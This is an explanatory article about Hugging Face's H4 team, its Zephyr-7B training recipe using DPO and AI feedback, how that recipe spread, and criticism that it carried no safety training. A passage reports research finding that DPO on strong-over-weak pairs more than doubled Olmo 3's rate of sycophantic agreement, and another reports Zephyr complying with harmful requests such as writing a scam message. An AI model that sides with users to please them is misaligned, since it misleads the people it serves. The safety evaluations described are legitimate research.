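# Hugging Face H4's influence on how open-weight language models are post-trained

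## The H4 team and the Zephyr recipe

H4 is a small research team at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts machine-learning models, datasets and code. Since 2023 the team has published models, data and software for turning open-weight language models into chat assistants. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers it acquires in training, and run the model or train it further. H4's best-known release is Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters from October 2023. OpenAI's models generated the example dialogues and graded the answers used to train Zephyr, and H4 collected no human judgements for the training.

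Along with the model, H4 published its recipe, meaning the data, code and settings others need to repeat the training. One view is that H4 opened alignment research (making models behave as people want) to people outside the large laboratories. Another is that it mainly spread capability tuning, or training for helpfulness or benchmark scores, and passed on little safety content, meaning data or tests meant to prevent harmful output. Both views depend on what the recipe contained and how well it worked.

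### The team and its releases

H4 stands for "helpful, honest, harmless and huggy". Hugging Face formed the team in January 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer on the team, said in TechCrunch's *Hugging Face has a two-person team developing ChatGPT-like AI models* (2023) that the release had prompted colleagues to ask what it would take to replicate ChatGPT with open-source libraries and models.

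TechCrunch counted two members, Tunstall and Edward Beeching, but 14 people had signed the Zephyr paper as "The H4 Team" a few weeks earlier (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*). TechCrunch probably counted the permanent core, while the paper credited everyone who helped. The paper marks only Tunstall and Beeching as equal contributors, and TechCrunch reported that several other Hugging Face teams supported them, including the one that evaluates models. Nine of the other twelve authors had also co-written either TRL, the software library H4 used for training, or the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models by automatic benchmarks. One of the nine, Nathan Lambert, helped develop Hugging Face's research on human feedback and later led post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, according to a speaker's biography at AI Engineer.

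H4 publishes its recipes in a code repository, Hugging Face's *The Alignment Handbook*, whose news list dates most of the main releases:

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Zephyr-7B-β, the second Zephyr model and the subject of the paper |
| November 2023 | The Alignment Handbook, with all the training code for Zephyr-7B-β; No Robots, a dataset of 10,000 instructions and answers written by people |
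| January 2024 | A comparison of Zephyr's training method with two alternatives, IPO and KTO |
| February 2024 | A recipe for Constitutional AI, which trains a model against a set of written principles |
| March 2024 | Zephyr 7B Gemma, built on Google's Gemma; StarChat2 15B, a coding assistant |
| April 2024 | Zephyr 141B, built on Mixtral 8x22B with the company Argilla and KAIST AI |
| August and November 2024 | Recipes for the small chat models SmolLM-Instruct v0.2 and SmolLM2-Instruct |
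| July 2025 | The full post-training recipe for SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model |

The name H4 is still in use in 2026, but it has few uses. In August, Hugging Face's page for the team still carried the old description, but its latest activity was mostly an update to a journal-club reading list. Tunstall now leads what his biography for a CERN lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, calls the post-training team. A Hugging Face job advertisement on the careers site Taro lists Zephyr among that team's successes, so the team looks like H4 under a later name. Its recent work includes ml-intern, an AI agent that reads papers, runs experiments and tunes models. Thomas Wolf, who also co-wrote the Zephyr paper, praised the team for ml-intern in April 2026. Tunstall's Hugging Face profile also lists the company's biology research group, which publishes *Carbon-X*, a 15-billion-parameter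 model for genomics.

### How a language model becomes an assistant

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but has not been trained specifically to answer questions. Post-training is all the training that follows to make the model useful as an assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, traces the term to OpenAI, which first used it prominently when it released GPT-4 in 2023.

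When H4 began, most developers were following a three-step procedure that OpenAI's InstructGPT had set in 2022. It is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learned to reproduce example answers to prompts. Next, people compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and marked the better one. Developers used this preference data to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts how much a person would like a given answer. In the last step, the fine-tuned model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), trained it to produce higher-scoring answers.

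RLHF works, but Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as complex and often unstable, since a developer has to train several models and generate text throughout the final step. A weak reward model also undermines the training that follows, which the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives as a reason to seek alternatives. Human comparisons are expensive too, and Meta had paid for a great many of them to build Llama2-Chat-70B, then the leading open-weight model trained with RLHF.

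H4 replaced both of the costly parts. It used preference judgements from a language model (AI feedback) instead of human comparisons, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford had published in May 2023, instead of the reward model and reinforcement learning. The whole procedure counts as distillation because Zephyr learned from the outputs and judgements of stronger models. Tunstall and colleagues aimed for answers that fit what the user wants, which they call intent alignment, and left the avoidance of harmful output to future work.

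### The two datasets

H4 started with Mistral 7B, a base model from the French company Mistral AI and, by H4's account, the strongest of its size at the time. For SFT the team used UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million dialogues that GPT-3.5-turbo had generated over 30 topics and 20 types of text. When first trained on the entire collection, the model capitalised words wrongly and prefaced answers with remarks about having no personal experiences, even when asked how to clean a car. H4 corrected the capitalisation errors, which affected about 5% of the data, and filtered out the unwanted kinds of answer. The team published the remaining dialogues, about 200,000, as UltraChat-200k.

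The preference data came from UltraFeedback, which Ganqu Cui and colleagues had built from 64,000 prompts. Four different language models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 scored every answer on criteria such as instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness. H4 turned the scores into pairs. The answer with the highest average score became the "chosen" one, and a random pick from the other three became the "rejected" one. The team picked at random, instead of always taking the worst answer, to add variety and make the task harder for the model, which learns a finer distinction when the rejected answer is only slightly worse.

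None of these answers came from Zephyr itself. Rafailov and colleagues, who invented DPO, say it ideally uses answers written by the model being trained. When that isn't possible, they advise first training the model on the chosen answers so that its outputs resemble the data. H4 skipped that step and went straight from training on UltraChat to DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs.

### Direct preference optimization

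DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF: find a model whose answers earn a high reward but which does not stray too far from a reference model, normally the model as it stood after SFT. A constant, β, sets the price of straying. For any reward function *r*, this problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* an answer, π(*y*|*x*) the probability that the model gives that answer, and *Z*(*x*) a factor that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards answers with high reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

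$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The factor *Z*(*x*) is very hard to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. DPO never needs it. In the Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of pairwise choice, the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so *Z*(*x*) cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to reduce, that involves nothing but the probabilities of the two models. Write π_θ for the model in training, and ρ(*y*) for its probability of giving an answer *y* divided by the reference model's:

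$$\rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here *y_w* is the chosen answer, *y_l* is the rejected answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. 𝔼 is the average over all pairs. Each term of the form β log ρ(*y*) is an implicit reward, which is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely.

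Before training, the model and the reference model are identical, so for any pair of answers both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 relative to the reference model and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3, the gap is 5. Multiplying by β, which is 0.1 in Zephyr, gives a margin of 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss falls to 0.474. The pair also affects later updates less, because DPO weights each pair by how badly the model still orders it, and here the weight drops from 0.5 to 0.38. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting a model could degenerate.

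Hugging Face kept this scheme in later work. For *SmolLM3* (2025), Tunstall, Beeching and their co-authors again ran SFT first and then a variant of DPO called Anchored Preference Optimization. For the model's reasoning mode, they treated answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as chosen and those from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model as rejected, instead of using a judge.

### The training run

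H4 trained the final Zephyr model for one epoch on UltraChat-200k and then for three epochs of DPO on the preference pairs, with β at 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Each experiment typically took two to four hours on 16 Nvidia A100 chips, or 32 to 64 chip-hours. That figure excludes the work others had put into the data, which included using GPT-4 to grade some 256,000 answers for UltraFeedback.

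The model card, the documentation page for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*, reports the implicit rewards after DPO on pairs that H4 had held back from training. They averaged −4.52 for chosen answers and −8.32 for rejected ones. Dividing by β shows that DPO had lowered the log-probability of chosen answers by about 45 on average, and that of rejected answers by about 83. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. Since probabilities must sum to one, the model had shifted probability towards other texts, which GPT-4 had never graded.

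The same page shows heavy overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. The training loss was near 0.50 at the end of the first epoch, fell to 0.09 soon after the second began, and finished at about 0.005. The loss on held-out pairs reached its lowest point, just under 0.50, after 400 of some 5,800 updates, then rose to end at 0.75, worse than the 0.693 of a model with no DPO training. The final model still ranked 78% of these pairs correctly. A pair with the average final margin of 3.80 would have a loss of only 0.02, so the high average loss must come from a minority of pairs that the model ranked wrongly by a large margin.

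H4 found that chat scores kept improving with further DPO training, past the point where machine learning practitioners would usually stop. One epoch of SFT followed by three of DPO gave the strongest model. With more than one epoch of SFT, longer DPO training made the scores worse. The team compared these schedules on MT-Bench, which it also used for its headline result, so that result is probably slightly inflated.

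### Results

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, the two main tests, both use GPT-4 as the judge. MT-Bench covers eight areas, from writing to mathematics. The model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 single questions, and its score is the share of cases in which the judge prefers the model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Tunstall and colleagues reported these scores, among others:

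| Model | Parameters | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 billion | 7.34 | 90.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct v0.1 | 7 billion | 6.84 | – |
| Xwin-LM v0.1 | 7 billion | 6.19 | 87.8 |
| Llama2-Chat-70B | 70 billion | 6.86 | 92.7 |
| WizardLM v1.0 | 70 billion | 7.71 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | undisclosed | 7.94 | 89.4 |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 8.99 | 95.3 |

Zephyr beat every other open model of its size in the comparison. It also beat Llama2-Chat-70B, a model ten times larger, on MT-Bench and came within two standard deviations of it on AlpacaEval. Xwin-LM's developers had also distilled preferences, but they used PPO, and their 7B model, unlike Zephyr's, did not start from Mistral 7B. The gap between the two therefore cannot be attributed to DPO alone.

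Mathematics and coding were weak. The Hugging Face model card gives a score of 12.7% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

To find out which steps mattered, H4 trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one epoch for each stage:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only, without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
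| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1 |

DPO alone failed, in part because the model never learned the chat format and kept printing the markers between speakers' turns after it had answered. Training on GPT-4's preferred answers by imitation lowered the scores on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. The comparison between chosen and rejected answers evidently provided useful information that the chosen answers alone did not. The scores show a large gain from DPO only on MT-Bench, although the paper describes the gain as large on both benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, one epoch of DPO added 0.4 points, well within the margin of error, and the clear improvement came with the three-epoch model. SFT on a good base model had already brought Zephyr to within about 0.2 points of Llama2-Chat-70B on MT-Bench.

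Tunstall and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is its use of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 is known to favour long answers, even incorrect ones, and models trained on its outputs. Zephyr was trained using GPT-4's scores, so some of its gain may reflect GPT-4's scoring biases more than any improvement a user would notice. On the Open LLM Leaderboard's multiple-choice tests, which need no judge, Zephyr again scored highest among the 7B models in the comparison. It scored higher than Llama2-Chat-70B on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions (57.4 against 44.9), but lower on the other three tests, including MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (61.4 against 69.8). The evidence that Zephyr was the best chat model of its size is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it matched one ten times larger.

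## The view that H4 opened alignment research to outsiders

In early 2023, few people outside large companies could afford the human comparisons that RLHF needed or get PPO to work. Supporters of this view argue that Zephyr showed how to avoid both problems, and that H4 published what others needed to do the same.

Lewis Tunstall and Nathan Lambert have made the case most directly. In the Zephyr paper, Tunstall and colleagues wrote that developers collected human feedback "often at enormous cost at scale", while their method required "only a few hours of training" and "no human annotation". They made no claim about who might now enter the field, but in May 2024 Lambert told a Stanford class that it had become "much easier to get into alignment research" (Lambert (2024), in *Life after DPO*).

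Lambert has a stake in this history because he co-wrote the Zephyr paper and then helped build several of the models that took DPO further at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. He has also raised some of the best objections to the view.

### Open preference training before Zephyr

The research group CarperAI released StableVicuna, an open chat model trained on preferences with PPO, in April 2023, before Zephyr. But Lambert says in another Stanford lecture, *Aligning Open Language Models*, that very few open developers could do this kind of training at the time. Hugging Face had already tried to widen access by publishing a way to run RLHF on a seven-billion-parameter model, perhaps on a single consumer graphics card. The method used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Weeks passed without anyone using the method to train a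 really good model. Lambert suspects that LoRA limited the results.

DPO also had a slow start. Rafailov and colleagues released their paper on 29 May 2023 and reported that the method needed "virtually no tuning of hyperparameters", the settings a developer chooses before training. Researchers read it, but more than four months passed before a DPO model attracted wide attention. Lambert recalled, "We were kind of losing hope on DPO at many times."

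The one setting that did need finding was the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves a model's weights. H4's peak rate for DPO was 5 × 10⁻⁷, one-fortieth of its rate for SFT. Practitioners joke that the only learning rate anyone needs is 3 × 10⁻⁴, 600 times H4's DPO rate. By May 2024 Lambert was calling Zephyr's "weird low learning rates" standard. Later developers have used somewhat higher rates. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that 2 × 10⁻⁶ was the best of five rates tested for Ai2's 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

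### The spread of DPO

Ai2 was the first to show that H4's settings worked on much larger models. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes Tülu 2, a family of chat models built on Meta's Llama 2 and trained with Zephyr's DPO procedure, using UltraFeedback pairs, three epochs and the same learning rate. The team was surprised that training was stable at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. At 70 billion, DPO raised the AlpacaEval score from 86.6% to 95.1%. But it lowered the score on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, from 53.6 to 35.8, and the average over seven tests fell slightly.

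Tülu 2 is the best-documented case of another institution reusing the recipe, although Lambert had co-written both papers. Many smaller developers followed. Lambert said of the winter of 2023–24, "Every week, there was a new, like, DPO model", in the November 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution titled *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*.

Larger projects then combined DPO with other methods, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks the model's answers to tasks such as mathematics problems and rewards the correct ones.

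| Date | Model | Place of DPO | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Zephyr-7B | After SFT | GPT-4's scores |
| November 2023 | Tülu 2 | After SFT | GPT-4's scores |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 | After SFT, in each of six rounds | New human comparisons every round |
| November 2024 | Tülu 3 | Between SFT and RLVR | GPT-4o's scores |
| July 2025 | SmolLM3 | After SFT, using a variant of DPO | A strong model's answers over a weak one's |
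| December 2025 | Olmo 3 Think | Between SFT and RLVR | A strong model's answers over a weak one's |

Llama 3 is the most prominent of these models. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, according to the survey *LLMs4All* (2025). But Meta did not adopt the rest of H4's approach. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta collected new preference annotations in every round and used only the latest batches for DPO. Llama 3 is therefore evidence that DPO spread, but not that AI feedback did.

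By 2025 most developers of open reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, were leaving out preference training. *Olmo 3* (2025) names SmolLM3 as an exception and argues for restoring the step. More SFT on answers from a strong Qwen model made Olmo 3 worse, but DPO on pairs that included such answers improved it. In the 32-billion-parameter version, DPO raised the score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition from 66.2% to 70.7%, and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 75.8% to 81.9%. Reinforcement learning also worked better after DPO than directly after SFT.

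### DPO against PPO

If DPO gives worse models than PPO, H4 popularised an inferior method because it was easy. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two by training the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with each method on the same data. The scores below are averages over six categories of ability. The model scored 56.8 before any preference training.

| Preference data | Who or what judged | DPO | PPO |
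|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | People | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | Votes on a website | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | AI | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. Its advantage was largest in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), while DPO did better on truthfulness by 2.5 points. The choice of data mattered far more. With DPO alone, the best and worst datasets in the table were 6.3 points apart. UltraFeedback, which H4 had chosen, ranked first of the 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues tried with DPO.

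On UltraFeedback, DPO achieved 4.2 of the 5.4 points that PPO gained over the starting model, close to Lambert's later rule of thumb that DPO gets "~80% or more of the final performance" (Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). PPO's extra points also require expensive hardware. Lambert reported that a 70-billion-parameter model and a reward model of the same size barely fitted on a 512-core cluster of Google's TPU chips. For a group with little money, better data is a more sensible investment than PPO, as Lambert also concluded on The Cognitive Revolution. The comparison therefore only slightly weakens the view that H4 widened access, though it shows that DPO gave up some quality.

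### Learning from weak answers

H4's recipe still relied on GPT-4 as a judge. Tülu 3 used the same kind of pipeline on a larger scale. 22 models wrote answers and GPT-4o graded them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that developers could do without both the strong judge and the strong answers.

Geng and colleagues started from the SFT version of Tülu 3, an eight-billion-parameter model that scored 76.0% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. They had two smaller Llama models, with three billion and one billion parameters, answer a set of prompts. They always marked the three-billion model's answer as chosen and the one-billion model's as rejected, without using a judge. DPO on these pairs raised the Tülu model's score to 81.5%, although the two smaller models scored only 75.7% and 44.4%.

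Plain fine-tuning on the same kind of data lowered the student's score. Geng and Lambert (2026) reported in *Research in the Wild* that the score fell to 70.3% when the student imitated the three-billion-parameter model and to 46.4% when it imitated the one-billion-parameter model. Imitation pulls a student towards its teacher's level, whereas DPO trains on the difference between two teachers. H4's own comparison of the two methods in 2023 had shown a milder version of this effect.

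Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier. Let θ* be the ideal direction for its parameters, and measure each teacher's skill by the cosine of the angle between its own parameters and θ*. Call this α_c for the better teacher and α_r for the worse one. Training towards the first and away from the second moves the student along the difference between their directions, *v*. If all the directions have length one, then

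$$\langle v,\theta^*\rangle=\alpha_c-\alpha_r>0$$

The student moves partly towards the ideal however weak both teachers are, as long as one is better than the other. The teachers' errors can still move the student in the wrong direction, but in a model with many parameters those errors rarely line up with the student's own.

The student averaged 63.4 over 11 benchmarks with a pair of small Qwen models as teachers, compared with 63.0 with Tülu 3's original preference data. Generating the chosen answers took about 6% of the original computation. But when the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the chosen answers and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model the rejected ones, the student got worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was then training it to avoid answers better than its own.

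DPO can also exaggerate a difference. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues started with a model that used about six bold headings per answer. They trained it on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two. After training, the model used 81 per answer, making nearly every word a heading.

Something similar may have happened with Olmo 3, whose chat version was trained partly on such pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the seven-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with users to please them, more than doubled after DPO. The rate was higher after training only on strong-over-weak pairs than after training only on pairs judged by GPT. Developers who save money by not using a judge may therefore need to spend more on testing.

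### What other researchers reused

In April 2024, Lambert said that "two or three data sets" were driving all the research in open alignment, and named UltraFeedback as one. Cui and colleagues deserve most of the credit for that dataset, although H4 supplied the ready-made pairs. UltraFeedback was still in use at the end of 2025, when it provided 32,778 of the 200,000 prompts in the DPO data for *Olmo 3*, but Ai2 replaced all the answers.

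Publishing the data also let others find its faults. While preparing Tülu 2, Ivison and colleagues discovered that UltraFeedback contained prompts from TruthfulQA, so they left that test out when comparing models trained on the dataset. Because Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback, its win over Llama2-Chat-70B on TruthfulQA is unreliable.

Researchers have also reused Zephyr's intermediate checkpoints, the saved weights from each stage of training. In September 2025 the page for Hugging Face's *H4 Alignment Handbook* listed these downloads:

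| Checkpoint | Training | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| zephyr-7b-sft-full | SFT only | 4,630 |
| zephyr-7b-dpo-full | SFT and DPO | 17 |
| zephyr-7b-sft-qlora | SFT only, with a low-memory version of LoRA | 1,220 |
| zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora | SFT and DPO, with the same technique | 14 |

People who only wanted a chatbot would probably have downloaded the main Zephyr release, which has its own page, so the demand for half-trained versions suggests that users wanted a common starting point for their own preference training. Download counts are a crude measure, though, since one automated script can fetch the same file many times. Zephyr also remains useful for studying what each stage of training does. *What a Weight Update Buys* (October 2026) compares the weights of a set of models, including Zephyr, before and after particular stages.

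TRL, the software library behind Zephyr, reached beginners as well as researchers. Hugging Face's free course, *a smol course*, uses it to teach SFT and DPO on small models that run on most personal computers, with no paid services. By around autumn 2025, about 6,400 GitHub users had starred the course and nearly 2,300 had made their own copies. These figures show an audience for this kind of training, but they don't measure how many people went on to do research.

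### The human data that outsiders lack

In the lecture where he called the field easier to enter, Lambert also said that outsiders "still don't really have the resources (e.g. human data)" to do RLHF as industry does. He added that he was too often in that position himself. The largest open collection of human-written and human-rated conversations was OpenAssistant, which more than 13,500 volunteers had produced by April 2023. A year later, nobody had released another of its size. Meta had published Llama's weights but not its human preference data, and Lambert had failed to persuade the company to release even a reward model.

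Money is the main obstacle for outsiders. According to the host of The Cognitive Revolution, human preference data was too expensive even for Ai2, which draws on the estate of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Ai2 used AI feedback instead, and with Tülu 3 a team of 10 to 15 people matched Meta's post-training on benchmarks, starting from the same Llama base model.

Companies buy human data partly for qualities that benchmarks don't measure. Lambert conceded on the podcast that Tülu 3 would not have as consistent a character as Anthropic's Claude, and said that developers had no evaluation for character. Ivison and colleagues found that UltraFeedback beat the public human datasets, but they could not test the private ones. H4's recipe made it cheap to study how models learn from preferences, but studying what people prefer still requires people, which leaves outsiders at a disadvantage.

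### The return of reinforcement learning

DPO was central to open post-training only briefly. In his 2026 overview, Lambert calls 2024 the year when "DPO dominates open models" and 2025 the year of RLVR. The turning point was DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, which made large-scale reinforcement learning the main source of a model's gains.

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes another change in recipes in 2026. Several developers now train separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then combine them by having a general model write its own answers and learn, token by token, to match the relevant specialist's probabilities. Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2 introduced the approach in January, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used ten or more specialists. Recipes changed partly because training for several skills in a single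 reinforcement-learning run eventually improves some at the expense of others. None of the 2026 recipes outlined in the survey lists DPO as a separate stage.

Because of this shift, the leading methods again require large amounts of compute. Ai2's full reinforcement-learning run for Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, according to Lambert. That is roughly 150,000 GPU-hours, more than two thousand times what a typical Zephyr experiment needed, for a model less than five times the size. A small group can still run DPO. *WildTrace*, an October 2026 study on detecting what data a model was trained on, used eight GPUs to train a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with DPO.

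## The view that H4 mainly spread capability tuning

H4's recipe made preference training inexpensive but included no safety training. H4 also started Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked thousands of open models on tests that did not measure harmful output.

The view that H4 mainly spread capability tuning combines two criticisms from different people. *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) found that Zephyr often complied with dangerous requests. *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023), an article for the newsletter SemiAnalysis, attacked the leaderboard. Neither judged H4's influence as a whole, so the wider conclusion is an inference from the two. The criticisms are also hard to combine, because Patel and Nishball doubted that the models were much good at anything.

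### Safety in the Zephyr recipe

Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged in their introduction that their work "does not consider safety considerations", such as whether the models give illegal advice.

H4's filters on UltraChat also removed some caution. The paper presents them as a way to remove phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", but in the model card, Hugging Face reports that "removing the in-built alignment of these datasets" raised the MT-Bench score and made Zephyr more helpful, but also made it likely to produce problematic text on request. The dialogues came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests, so a model trained on the unfiltered dialogues would probably have picked up some of that caution. The paper does not report how many refusals the filters removed.

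DPO did not make up for the loss. The paper's appendix shows how Zephyr answered two prompts with harmful intent, before and after DPO. Asked to "roast" the user, the SFT model was rude, while the DPO model offered polite criticism. Both models wrote a scam text message when asked for one. The DPO model's message offered a free iPhone in return for bank details, and the model added a disclaimer that the message was fake and educational. Tunstall and colleagues suggested that adding red-teaming examples (prompts designed to provoke harmful output) to the DPO step would probably make the model safer.

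Ivison and colleagues later measured how UltraFeedback affected Tülu 2's safety. The Llama 2 base model scored 32.7 on their safety tests, and SFT raised the score to 91.8. DPO on UltraFeedback left it at 91.9, while DPO on only the UltraFeedback prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, lowered it to 87.5. UltraFeedback therefore preserved the safety Tülu 2 had learned during SFT but added almost none. For Zephyr, however, H4 had filtered the caution out of the SFT data.

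### Zephyr's safety scores

Vidgen and colleagues wrote 100 plain English prompts that almost any assistant should refuse. The prompts covered suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, physical harm, illegal items, scams, fraud and child abuse. Three trained annotators labelled the answers of 15 models, and all three agreed on 92% of the answers.

*ALERT* (2024) describes a much larger test, with about 15,000 prompts. Most came from an Anthropic dataset of people's attempts to provoke harmful answers. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers in each test.

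| Model | 100 prompts, human labels | 15,000 prompts, classifier labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | 0 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Zephyr-7B-α | 9 | – |
| Vicuna | 24 | 4.3 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 36 | 22.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 49 | 24.6 |

Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had put through several rounds of safety training, was almost perfect on both tests. Zephyr-β answered more than a third of the 100 prompts unsafely, and more than half of those about scams and fraud. Vidgen and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, not the 70-billion-parameter version that Zephyr had beaten on MT-Bench.

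Llama Guard is built on Llama 2, so it might favour a related model. The *ALERT* team therefore repeated the check with Google's Perspective API and again found no harmful answers from Llama 2. That is weak support, because Vidgen and colleagues found that Perspective labelled only 72% of answers correctly. Their human annotators also found no unsafe answers from Llama 2, which is better evidence.

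Zephyr-β did slightly better than Mistral 7B Instruct, the chat model Mistral AI made from the same base, though the difference on the 100 prompts could be due to chance. According to *ALERT*, Zephyr was less safe on hate speech and sexual content but safer in most other categories, including cybercrime, where 14% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 44% for Mistral's model. Zephyr was therefore not unusually dangerous for a small open model in 2023. Training on human-written data did not guarantee safety. A model trained on the volunteers' conversations from OpenAssistant gave unsafe answers to 60 of the 100 prompts.

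The difference between the two Zephyr models is more troubling for H4. Vidgen and colleagues note that α and β shared a base model and datasets, and differed in training details such as the number of epochs. Yet the share of unsafe answers rose from 9% for α to 36% for β, while the MT-Bench score rose from 6.88 to 7.34. If the datasets were the same, the filters cannot explain the change, and something in the later tuning must have made the model less safe. H4 compared training schedules on MT-Bench and published no safety scores, so the team may not have noticed. This is the most direct evidence that H4 traded safety for chat performance, but it rests on one pair of models.

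### H4's defence

Both the paper and the model card warn readers of this, and the card adds that Zephyr has neither safety training based on human preferences nor the output filters that ChatGPT has. The paper also thanks Yacine Jernite for advice on responsible model releases. Tunstall and colleagues say the cause is that distillation works only with the outputs of publicly available models, and that safety data of this kind is harder to curate. H4 published its Constitutional AI recipe four months later.

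Because H4 published warnings, it can't fairly be accused of misleading people. The warnings are a weaker defense against complaints about its influence, since a developer can reuse the data and settings without passing the warnings on. Safety data is hard to distill, which explains why H4 added none, but not why it removed caution that was already there.

H4 also had a way to reduce the harm without further training, which was to put a safety instruction before each prompt. The example code on Zephyr's model card uses the same kind of instruction, but to make the model talk like a pirate. When Vidgen and colleagues added Mistral's short safety instruction, the share of unsafe answers from Zephyr-β fell from 36% to 17%. They did not test whether the instruction also made the model refuse harmless requests.

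### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Developers who never used H4's recipe could still compete on its leaderboard. The leaderboard's maintainers described its origin in June 2024, in Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. The company's RLHF team wanted to compare its models with published ones, but papers often gave scores without the code to reproduce them, or used prompts that raised the model's score. So the team decided to run every model on the same questions in the same way.

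Clémentine Fourrier, the leaderboard's lead maintainer, said in Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201* that a shared evaluation method mattered because changing only the layout of the MMLU questions could move a model's score by 30 points out of 100. She said the leaderboard began in 2023 as an internal research project with a few models the team had evaluated by hand. Outside developers started using it so quickly that after a month and a half Hugging Face gave it to her and the engineer Nathan Habib to run as a public service.

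By June 2024 the leaderboard had drawn more than two million visitors in ten months, and its maintainers had evaluated over 7,500 models. Some startups wrote to thank the maintainers, saying that a high rank had helped them raise money.

Edward Beeching and Lewis Tunstall of H4 chose the first benchmarks by looking for the scores that appeared in every major paper. The maintainers later added others, then replaced the whole set in 2024:

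| What the benchmarks test | First version, from 2023 | Second version, from June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, ARC | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | MATH (hardest questions only) |
| Common sense and reasoning | HellaSwag, WinoGrande | BBH, MuSR |
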